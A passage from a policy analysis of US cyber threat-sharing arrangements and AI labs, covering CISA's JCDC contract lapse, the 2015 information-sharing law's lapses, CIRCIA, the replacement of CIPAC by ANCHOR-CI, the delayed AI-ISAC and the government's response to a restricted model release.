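The ICF contract expired at a bad time for AI companies in particular. Many of CISA's meetings with industry had already stopped after Noem ended CIPAC, the legal framework for closed meetings between government and industry, in March 2025 (Federal News Network, 2025, *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*). DHS did not unveil a replacement until July 2026 (FDD, 2026, *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track*). Two days before the contract expired, the White House had called on DHS to create the AI-ISAC, a new center for sharing information about AI security.

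### What happened after September 2025

No public record shows whether DHS restored the ICF contract, gave the work to another company or moved it to federal employees. Funding for the last 10 contractors was due to run out the day before the autumn shutdown began.

In September of that year, Nick Andersen, who had led CISA's cybersecurity division for less than a month, said that the cuts to staff and programs had not hindered the agency's work, according to CyberScoop's *CISA work not ‘degraded’ by Trump administration cuts, top agency official says*. His later hiring drive as acting director suggests that he came to see a staff shortage, though not necessarily in the JCDC.

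Even a renewed contract would have faced problems in 2026. After that year's long DHS funding lapse, the head of a trade group for federal contractors told Government Executive (2026) that the effects would probably last through the year's end. His members have an interest in stressing the damage, but contractors who go unpaid for weeks tend to move to other work.

There is also no public record that the AI group has met since the playbook came out, that CISA has revised the playbook, or that any company has used it to report an incident. Companies would expect CISA to keep their reports confidential, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that the playbook has gone unused. The lack of any record of meetings or revisions is stronger evidence of inactivity, since CISA had publicized both the exercises and the playbook.

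CISA still wants to work with companies. In October 2026 it promised to deepen its partnerships over the next four years (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The next month, Geller (2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*) described a memo in which Andersen made leading national cyber defense one of the agency's main priorities. The JCDC would be an obvious tool for both, but its current staff size is not public. On AI, the White House has been turning to others, and CISA was absent from its new AI task force in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

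### What a lab could count on in August 2025

If an AI lab with a response plan built on the playbook had noticed someone copying data from the servers that held its model weights on a Saturday in August 2025, it could still have filled in the checklist and sent it to CISA or called the FBI. CISA's reporting channels did not depend on ICF.

A major AI lab that reported an intrusion could not count on timely help. Somebody had to read the report, work out which other companies might have seen the same intruder, and get them all on a call. With so few people left to do this, help might have come on Saturday afternoon or the following week, and a theft of model weights could be over by then. The federal employees may well have given the lab top priority, but it could not have known that in advance.

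From outside DHS, the help also looked unlikely to last. The remaining contractors were on two-week terms, with a final date about a month away. The playbook bound neither side, so DHS broke no promise to the lab by letting the contract expire, and it had no obligation to warn the lab that its plan had stopped working.

The JCDC's competence is harder to judge. The lapse probably hurt its coordination more than its technical skill, since much of the contractors' known work was administrative. But members had complained about a shortage of technical experts well before the lapse, and CISA's chief AI officer had left in February. The exercises' most lasting benefit to labs may have been the names of their counterparts at other companies, whom they could call without CISA's help.

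The lab's information was more secure than its access to help. The color codes still applied, and CISA had said it would withhold trade secrets from public records requests. Companies could also qualify for the protections of the 2015 sharing law if they followed its rules. But that law was due to expire on September 30, the same day that funding for the last 10 contractors was due to run out.

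## The 2015 information-sharing law and its two lapses

Congress let the 2015 sharing law expire on September 30, 2025. It renewed the law six weeks later, let it lapse again for a few days that winter, and has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension expires on December 11, 2026. Companies could still share threat data during the lapses, but without legal protections that matter mainly when someone sues, opens an investigation or requests the records.

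### What the law allows

The law lets a company monitor its own network for threats, defend it, and share threat indicators with other companies and the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". For these activities only, that phrase overrides statutes such as the Stored Communications Act, which limits what an online service may reveal about its users.

A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a feature of an attack. The law's examples include suspicious scanning of a network, a way around a security control, a software flaw, a trick that makes an employee let the attacker in, and the channel through which an attacker controls a hacked machine. A description of the harm from an incident, including what the attacker took, also counts. Companies can also share defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a malicious address, as long as the measures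 do not damage somebody else's system.

All of this requires a "cybersecurity threat", which the law defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate a consumer terms-of-service agreement.

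Before sharing threat data, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Staff can review the data themselves, or the company can use software set up to do this. For example, a company sharing a phishing email can include the attacker's address but usually has to remove the names of the employees who received it.

Companies can share threat data with each other directly or through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which serves firms in a single industry. They can share it with the government through CISA's automated exchange, by web form or by email. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company joins the automated exchange by signing an agreement and connecting a server to its security equipment, so that threat indicators pass between machines in real time. CISA must then share what it receives with other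 agencies, including the Justice Department, which contains the FBI, and the Defense Department, which contains the NSA.

The law protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information if it reports through CISA's channels, but generally not if it goes to the FBI first. Most of the law's other protections still apply in that case. An AI lab that called its nearest FBI office after a break-in, a natural first step, could therefore miss the strongest protection even while the law was in force.

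### When the protections were missing

According to CISA's guidance, as cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The November extension ran through January 30. After the second lapse, Congress extended the law to September 30, 2026, in its main spending act for the year. A stopgap funding bill later moved the expiry to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

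Because each extension was part of a funding bill, the protections now depend on budget disputes that have little to do with cybersecurity. As of December 5, six days before the deadline, there was no public news of another extension.

Anything a company shared before a lapse stays protected. The law's expiry clause keeps its rules in effect for earlier actions and for information obtained through those actions, so a lab that sent threat indicators to CISA in September 2025 did not lose its protection for them in October.

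It is less clear whether the renewals cover information that companies shared during the gaps. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill in the autumn of 2025 that would have made the liability protections retroactive. Congress has not passed it, and CISA's guidance still lists both periods as gaps. A cautious lawyer would assume that the law does not protect anything a company first shared during them.

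### One break-in, reported on two dates

Suppose an AI lab finds that hackers working for a foreign state used an engineer's stolen login token to enter its network, ran an unfamiliar program, and began copying a file of model weights to a server abroad. The lab wants to give CISA and a rival lab the server's address, the program's fingerprint, an account of how the hackers got in, and a note that they were after the weights. Staff first remove the engineer's name and some customer prompts from the same machine. They then send the information to CISA through its web form and directly to the rival's security team.

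The lab's legal position depends on whether it does this on October 20, 2025, during the first lapse, or on November 20, after the renewal.

| Question | October 20 (lapse) | November 20 (law in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a customer sue the lab for sharing the data? | Yes, and the lab must rely on ordinary contract and privacy law | Courts must dismiss the suit if the lab followed the law's rules |
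| Can the exchange with the rival violate antitrust law? | Possibly, though federal antitrust agencies called this unlikely in 2014 | No, as long as the labs exchange only threat data or help with an attack |
| Can outsiders get the report through a public records request? | CISA has to show that an ordinary exemption applies, such as the one for confidential business information | No, the report is exempt under federal and state law |
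| Does telling CISA waive legal privilege or trade secret protection? | An opponent in court could argue that it does | No |
| Can a regulator use the report against the lab? | The law sets no limit | Not to penalize lawful conduct, though the report may inform new cybersecurity rules |

The server's address and the program's fingerprint carry little legal risk on either date. The account of the break-in is more sensitive, because it may reveal that the lab overlooked the theft for weeks or that its controls were weak. During a lapse, a lawyer might approve the address and fingerprint within the hour but hold back the account. CISA would still receive a report, but without the information that would help another lab find the same weakness.

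Sharing data with the rival depends more on the law than reporting to CISA does. The leading labs compete directly for customers and staff, so regular private contact between them can look suspicious. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement still applies when the law lapses, but it does not stop a private plaintiff from suing. The rival also loses its legal protection for receiving the data during a lapse, so its lawyers may hesitate too.

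Even when the law is in force, it does not protect the lab from lawsuits over the break-in itself. On either date, customers whose data the hackers took could sue the lab for poor security.

### Do stolen weights and misused models count?

The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specifically address AI. This makes little difference for the theft of model weights, because weights are information on a computer system, copying them without permission harms their confidentiality, and the law lists a description of stolen information as an example of an indicator. The law also covers secretly altering a model's training data, because that harms the integrity of information.

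Misuse of a model is harder to classify. If hackers use a lab's model to break into a hospital, the addresses and methods they use against the hospital are ordinary threat indicators, and the lab can share them. If a user talks the model into giving instructions for making a poison, the user has defeated a safeguard, but one that protects people outside the company. The law is about protecting information systems and the information on them, so it might not cover a lab that sent the user's prompts to a competitor.

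Distillation falls in between, because the distiller sends questions and gets answers as any customer would. The law's exclusion applies if the distiller only broke a consumer terms-of-service agreement. Labs have a better case when the distiller uses stolen payment details or thousands of fake accounts to get around limits, since that looks like defeating a security control. A business contract also helps their case, because the exclusion mentions only consumer agreements.

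Even then, labs would have to be careful about what they exchanged. A lab's list of accounts it suspects of distillation could be seen as a customer list, which the law does not permit competitors to swap.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that he would "absolutely" like Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The law may therefore not fully protect a kind of sharing that federal agencies recommended in their September advisory on distillation.

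### Did companies share less?

No public figures show how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses. The longest series, from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covers only CISA's automated exchange and stops in 2024.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
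| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators depended heavily on single contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped participating. CISA said the agency left over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security company that joined in March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that company, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

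Participation better reflects how many organizations found the exchange worth the effort, and it halved between 2020 and 2021. The law still had more than four years to run, so legal uncertainty can't explain the drop. The Record reported in 2024 that the inspector general blamed the decline partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A year later, the recommendation to create a strategy was still open.

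The law's antitrust exemption did not reassure every company. Justice Department officials told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that some companies feared antitrust trouble from sharing information. The office's review covered 2023 and 2024, when the exemption was in force. Some company lawyers may not know about the exemption or may not trust it.

The exchange kept running through the first lapse. CISA had no final plan for the exchange as late as September 2025, when officials told the inspector general that they would weigh its cost of about $1 million a month against a likely drop in volume. On the last day before the expiry, CISA said it would keep the exchange running (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service thinks the exchange may not need the 2015 law, since DHS began building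 it under older powers.

Business groups describe the stakes much more strongly. On November 1, 2026, 35 industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to renew the law for ten years. They argued in a letter that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders will keep up only if they share information quickly, which depends on legal certainty (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

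That reasoning is plausible, since a legal review that takes two days is a bigger problem when attackers need only hours. But the groups represent companies that benefit from protection against lawsuits whether or not it makes them share more. The published excerpts from the letter also contain no evidence that sharing fell during either lapse.

Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He is well placed to know, and because he favors renewal, he has no obvious reason to play down the damage. But his view may not hold for companies outside his alliance. Its members joined in order to share and have had years to build trust and agree on terms. A company without such ties has more reason to consult its lawyers before sharing.

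Daniel suspected that newcomers were affected more, saying the law's "uncertain status" had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from expanding what they share. This part of his account is more relevant to AI labs, because they have had little time to develop common habits for reporting attacks on models. He also saw fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. For a lab that wants warnings, the drop in alerts may matter more than the law's lapses.

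The Government Accountability Office (GAO) heard similar concerns from experts it convened from government, industry and universities. Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Bureaucracy Times reported that GAO's experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. They also said the law's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. GAO listed better threat sharing among 16 options for policymakers, with long-term liability protection as one way to achieve it. These are expert opinions, and GAO did not measure how much companies shared.

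The lapses probably did modest damage. Established partners seem to have kept sharing, perhaps with less detail, while newer ones had another reason to wait. The Congressional Research Service had warned that the market for outside security services might collapse without the law's explicit permissions, but there is no sign that six weeks without them caused a collapse. A longer lapse could do more damage, because contracts would come up for renewal and lawyers would stop assuming that Congress was about to fix the problem.

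### Why the Senate is stuck

Most of the people involved want to renew the law. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would extend the law through 2035 with some changes. Peters and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed a ten-year extension without changes. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also asked Congress for a simple extension.

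Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked any long-term renewal that doesn't include his free speech amendment, which would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. Paul told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal for the government to send the FBI to Twitter's headquarters or to threaten Facebook. He objects to CISA's contacts with platforms under President Biden, including those about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

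Paul's concern is serious. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to tell an official's request from an order. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a case about such contacts lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful. A widely supported bill also gives Paul bargaining power that a separate bill on speech would not.

Peters accuses Paul of confusing the 2015 law with the agency that shares its initials. The law covers technical data about attacks, and its definition of a threat already excludes speech that the First Amendment protects. Renewing it would not authorize anyone to ask Facebook to remove a post. The Biden administration denied that CISA's work had limited free speech and said the agency had ended that work anyway. The Trump administration agrees with Paul about the agency's work but still wants the law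 renewed without conditions.

A ban on pressure could also affect ordinary security work, depending on its wording. Officials would need to know whether they could still put a hacked agency in touch with social media companies, as the JCDC did for Albania in 2022.

Congress could get around the dispute by extending the law in the annual defense bill. The House version, passed on July 22, 2026, would extend it to 2035, but the Senate version would not, and that version failed a procedural vote on July 14. The 35 groups want negotiators to keep the House's language. But the defense bill often passes at the end of the year or early in the next one, so even a successful deal could come after December 11. Without another stopgap, the law would lapse a third time.

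Unfinished bills die when the new Congress begins in January, and Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, cosponsors his simple ten-year extension. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give lawmakers time to rewrite the definitions for AI.

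Critics have also objected to the law on privacy grounds since before it passed. In 2015 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, cast the only vote against an early version in the Senate Intelligence Committee, and groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it. They objected that the law overrides privacy statutes, that a company must remove only the personal data it *knows* is irrelevant, and that the data then flows to the NSA and the FBI. The government may also use what it receives to investigate certain other crimes, including identity fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

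Official reviews have found little sign of the abuses that critics feared. The agencies told their inspectors general that in 2023 and 2024 they received no notices of improperly shared personal data and knew of no harm to anyone's privacy. Senior prosecutors could not recall a criminal case in which information shared under the law was used as evidence.

These findings rest largely on the agencies' reports about themselves. The Justice Department does not track how often prosecutors use shared data, and a person whose details were in an indicator would rarely find out. The privacy objection may also become more important if AI labs share more, because the evidence of an attack on a model can include long conversations between people and the model, which reveal much more about a person than a malicious address does.

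### Compulsory reporting

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting, makes reporting mandatory for covered companies. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, they will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, counted from when they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If a company does not comply, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

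CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the CIRCIA reporting rule. The rule has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, so no company has to report under it yet. Officials are still looking for ways to encourage voluntary reports. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, described a November 12 discussion in which a federal AI task force considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

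CISA's proposed rule from April 2024 would cover any organization in a critical infrastructure sector that is larger than a small business, as well as some smaller ones. CISA estimated that this would include about 316,000 organizations. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and the proposal also specifically covers companies that supply software or computing services to the federal government. The largest AI labs would therefore almost certainly have to report. The final rule could be narrower, since many companies complained that the proposal was too broad.

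The theft of model weights would probably qualify as a serious incident, because the proposed test includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. Distillation through ordinary customer accounts probably would not, since the attacker never breaks into the system. CIRCIA would thus cover the hypothetical lab's report to CISA, but the lab could still decide whether to warn its rival.

Companies that report under CIRCIA get protections much like those in the 2015 law. Nobody can sue them for submitting a report, the report is exempt from public records requests, and regulators face limits on using it. These protections don't expire, and they also apply to incident reports that companies submit voluntarily, so they may have given the lab some protection for its report to CISA even on October 20. They don't apply to information that one lab shares with another.

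Congress has thus given incident reports to CISA a firmer legal basis than the continual sharing of threat data among companies, which might prevent incidents. It could close the gap by renewing the 2015 law for a long period. It could also require some companies to share. The Congressional Research Service mentions cloud providers and security firms as candidates because they see attacks on many customers at once. Either change would make sharing more dependable, but under a requirement those companies could no longer refuse to share.

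California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A New York law signed in December 2025 sets a 72-hour deadline.

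The California law is about dangerous AI and covers little espionage. It counts unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a lab's weights in December 2026 and nobody was hurt, neither CIRCIA nor the California law would require the lab to report the theft.

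## The closed industry councils and the promised AI sharing center

The 2015 sharing law mainly covers technical data about attacks. Companies and agencies also need to discuss things this data doesn't cover, such as which systems to restore first after a large attack, or a weakness that a whole industry will need years to fix. For almost two decades, they had many of these discussions in closed meetings under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025 and took nearly 16 months to establish a replacement. In July 2025, the White House ordered a sharing center for AI security, the AI-ISAC, but there is no public sign that it has opened.

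### What CIPAC allowed

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an agency that regularly asks the same group of outsiders for joint advice has to announce the meetings in advance, open them to the public and make the materials available. A power company would be unlikely to describe an unpatched flaw in a public meeting. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary of homeland security exempt a committee from these rules, and DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) under that exemption in 2006.

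Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had two councils. Companies and trade associations ran one and chose its members, while the agencies that oversee or assist the sector made up the other. The two met together or in smaller working groups, and a CISA official attended every meeting to check that it followed the rules. CISA also worked with the councils to make sure enough members held security clearances. Outside experts could attend by invitation but could not help write the councils' advice.

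The exemption was narrower than its reputation suggested. CISA (2024) explained in an FAQ that meetings in which officials only briefed companies did not need the exemption. Anyone could also file a public records request for CIPAC documents, though officials could withhold trade secrets and certain other material.

Many in industry believed that CIPAC also protected them from lawsuits. A former DHS official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* called it a "very understood and very counted-on liability shield" that let chief executives speak openly. But DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) has no clause that limits lawsuits or grants antitrust immunity. It tells participants to mark any information that other laws protect, such as threat indicators.

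CIPAC therefore mostly added privacy, which has legal value because a plaintiff or regulator can't quote what was said in a closed meeting. That privacy also covered subjects that the 2015 law may not, such as a frank account of how badly prepared an industry is. And if executives thought they were legally protected, they probably said more, regardless of what the charter provided.

### How DHS ended it

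DHS renewed CIPAC for two more years on September 9, 2024, according to CISA's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Renewals and Terminations* (2024). Six months later Noem ended it, which the charter allowed the secretary to do at any time. An archived CISA web page, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, links the decision to Executive Order 14217, which President Trump had issued in February 2025 to shrink the federal bureaucracy.

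Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. The following February, Nick Andersen said CIPAC had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity and that makers of industrial control systems had to squeeze into the information technology council.

The second complaint is fair. The first may be true of the original 2006 charter, but the 2022 version mentions cybersecurity throughout and lets agencies set up temporary groups for urgent threats. Setting them up may have been slow in practice, since the former DHS official said every new council needed its own charter and the secretary's approval. These are reasons to reform CIPAC, but DHS could have kept it running in the meantime. The savings must have been small, since CIPAC's estimated annual cost in the charter was about $1.1 million plus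 the equivalent of five full-time employees.

Companies could still meet among themselves, and CISA could still brief them, but they could no longer meet regularly with officials in private to agree on joint advice. The oil and natural gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to FDD. Representatives of several other sectors said they had also stopped discussing some sensitive issues with federal agencies. There is no public count of the meetings that stopped.

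CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that many infrastructure operators also lost access to threat intelligence and other federal support. The open-meeting rules can't fully explain this, because briefings never needed an exemption from them. CISA was losing hundreds of employees that spring, and some officials may have canceled meetings because they weren't sure what the law still allowed.

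### The replacement

DHS established the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), with an official notice on July 1, 2026. Early reports called it ANCHOR. Leadership turmoil at the department had delayed the plan for months.

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses industry members | The companies in each sector | CISA's director has the final say |
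| Councils | Mostly one pair per sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
| Exempt from open-meeting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Length of each term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |

FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. ANCHOR-CI does keep the exemption from open-meeting rules. It gives companies no special protection from lawsuits, but CIPAC's 2022 charter didn't provide any either.

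The doubts could still keep companies from sharing information. Errol Weiss, security chief of the sharing center for health care, said the government needs to address the legal risks that often stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* noted that Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water industry's center found both the missing protections and the limited terms "concerning". CIPAC had the same two-year terms, but few people worried about them until a secretary ended CIPAC partway through a term.

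CISA's control over membership is a bigger change. It could help the agency bring the right people together quickly in an emergency, but it also makes a company's seat depend on the government's approval. A company in a public dispute with the administration might wonder whether it would get one. CISA must also approve each council's leaders and outside experts, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. The official notice left out many of the rules on meetings, ethics and records in CIPAC's charter, though HSToday expected them to appear later in bylaws.

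AI labs could have a clearer place under ANCHOR-CI than they had under CIPAC. The most natural council for a lab under CIPAC was the one for information technology, which Andersen said had become the "everything council". ANCHOR-CI allows councils for industries that span several sectors, and HSToday lists cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms among those that previously had no obvious council to join. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that in September 2026 CISA was still reviewing applications from existing groups that wanted to continue under the new system, and there is no public sign of a council for AI.

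CISA has meanwhile picked about 100 important infrastructure companies for direct talks about their security, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). Talks with one company at a time generally don't need an exemption from the open-meeting rules. But unlike a council, they can't let companies hear about each other's problems and agree on a common response.

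### The AI-ISAC

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for a center for sharing AI security information, federal guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and the sharing of known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that those channels depend on the 2015 information-sharing law. The law first lapsed ten weeks after the plan came out.

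DHS was to lead the center, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's main point of contact with the leading AI labs. Its stated purpose was to spread information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI companies would probably share threat information with each other and the government, which could then alert other businesses. For example, a lab that found a way to hijack AI agents could tell CISA, which could warn hospitals and banks that use similar agents.

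The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. A federal department would lead it, whereas members usually run the existing ISACs. Both differences could make sharing harder. AI labs compete with each other, unlike water utilities in different cities. If the labs' customers also belonged to the center, a lab might hesitate to share a flaw in its model before fixing it. Having officials in charge could add to companies' existing fear of regulation.

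The center's design and leadership were still undecided when Andersen spoke at an industry event on February 3, 2026, more than six months after the White House ordered the center. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the most important part was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership.

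There has been little public news of the center since. In early July, the most recent article on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC page was still about Andersen's February remarks. That is weak evidence on its own, because agencies can work for months without coverage. But others were still proposing ways to fill the same gap. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued that summer for an AI "threat fusion center" and described similar proposals from several think tanks. She was more worried about biological weapons than hacking and conceded that channels for sharing cyber threats were better developed.

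### A separate, parallel group

Reporters differed on Andersen's main worry about the AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted to get the center right so that companies would not feel they had to build "a separate, parallel group" later. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported nearly the opposite, that he did not want a government body running parallel to what industry was already doing. Nextgov's account is closer to CyberScoop's.

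Andersen may well have meant both versions, but they call for different responses. If companies are waiting for the government, every month of delay makes them more likely to give up and build something themselves. If they already have their own arrangements, the government should take time to learn what those arrangements lack.

The second version fits the leading labs better. They were already sharing some threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, so the delay can't have caused them to set it up. The government has also added to the duplication. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share vulnerabilities found by AI, which is a large part of what the AI-ISAC was for (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

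The end of CIPAC is a better example of what Andersen feared. By May 2026, with no replacement in place, industry had formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reported that the alliance's biggest goal was to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. The alliance announced an expansion that September, when ANCHOR-CI already existed (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). Its leaders say it complements the existing councils and sharing centers. It may also have formed for other reasons, since many companies had previously complained about crisis planning.

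A group like this can replace only part of what companies lost. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that industry groups working without the government lack its intelligence, CyberMaterial reported.

Better evidence would come from the labs. If the delay pushed them to build their own system, the founding documents or budget requests of new groups might mention the missing center, and sharing among labs should have grown faster after the winter of 2025–26, when it became clear that the center would be late. Stronger evidence would be a lab that had set aside staff for the AI-ISAC and then moved them to a private group. No such evidence is public. If the AI-ISAC does open, labs that were only filling a gap should be willing to move some of their sharing there, while labs that prefer to keep the government at a distance will send a representative but share little.

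### Whether to invest in the relationship

The loss of CIPAC hurt the companies that had put the most into it. Some had spent years building trust with officials, getting clearances for their staff and running working groups. Many of those contacts survived, but without the arrangement that made them useful. A company deciding whether to do the same under ANCHOR-CI has to consider that a new secretary could end it just as quickly. Mullin, the current secretary, is reportedly determined to repair relations with infrastructure operators, but that helps only while he or someone with similar views holds the job.

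AI labs lost much less when CIPAC ended, because they never had a council. For them, its end is mainly a warning that federal arrangements may not last. The delay of the AI-ISAC affects them more directly, though it took away nothing they already had. A lab's security chief planning a budget in late 2025 had to guess whether the federal center would open within months. Paying for a private alternative might have been a waste if it did, but waiting would have left the lab with neither if it didn't.

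The delay in opening the AI sharing center is also easier to defend than ending CIPAC with no replacement ready, which probably did more damage to trust. New federal bodies are often late, and rushing out a center that duplicated the labs' own work could have been worse than waiting. But a promise that officials neither keep nor withdraw can do harm for a long time, because it gives companies a reason to keep putting off their own plans.

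A sensible lab would start with inexpensive steps that are useful whether or not the AI-ISAC opens. It could name a contact who answers at night, agree with rivals on a common format for describing attacks, and keep the phone numbers of a few people at CISA and the FBI. Hiring staff with clearances or building a secure room for classified briefings makes sense only if the government stays involved.

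## Gold Eagle and the shift of AI cyber work away from CISA

The government became more involved in AI security in 2026, but mostly through agencies other than CISA. The shift began in April, when Anthropic withheld its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June President Trump ordered the Treasury Department to set up what became known as Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for such flaws. In October he chose the director of national intelligence to lead a task force on AI. CISA has a supporting role in Gold Eagle and no visible role in the task force.

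### Who had access to Mythos

Nolan (2026) reported on April 7 that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The company therefore gave it first to organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access.

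| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the limited release |
| April 19 | Axios reports that the NSA is using Mythos |
| April 21 | Axios reports that CISA has no access, while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is reportedly testing the model |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries |
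| June | CISA gets full access |

The NSA had Anthropic's Mythos model even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). CISA had received only a briefing on the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Treasury and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were still negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

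CISA waited about two months for the model and got it at roughly the time Anthropic was opening the program to power and water companies, which look to CISA for advice. Even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for how the agency should use it, an official told Defense One. Its article, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), also cites complaints from other federal technology leaders about poor briefings.

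It is not clear who caused the delay. Anthropic chose the first users, the White House was negotiating for the agencies, and CISA had lost its chief AI officer. The delay also doesn't prove that anyone got worse advice, since the NSA or a Glasswing partner could have told CISA what the model found. But two people familiar with the government's response to Mythos told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in it. One industry source described the agency as present but not actively involved.

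### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after calling off an earlier ceremony hours before it was due to start. Frazier attributed the delay to David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, who reportedly argued that labs were already cooperating and that the order might slow American innovation.

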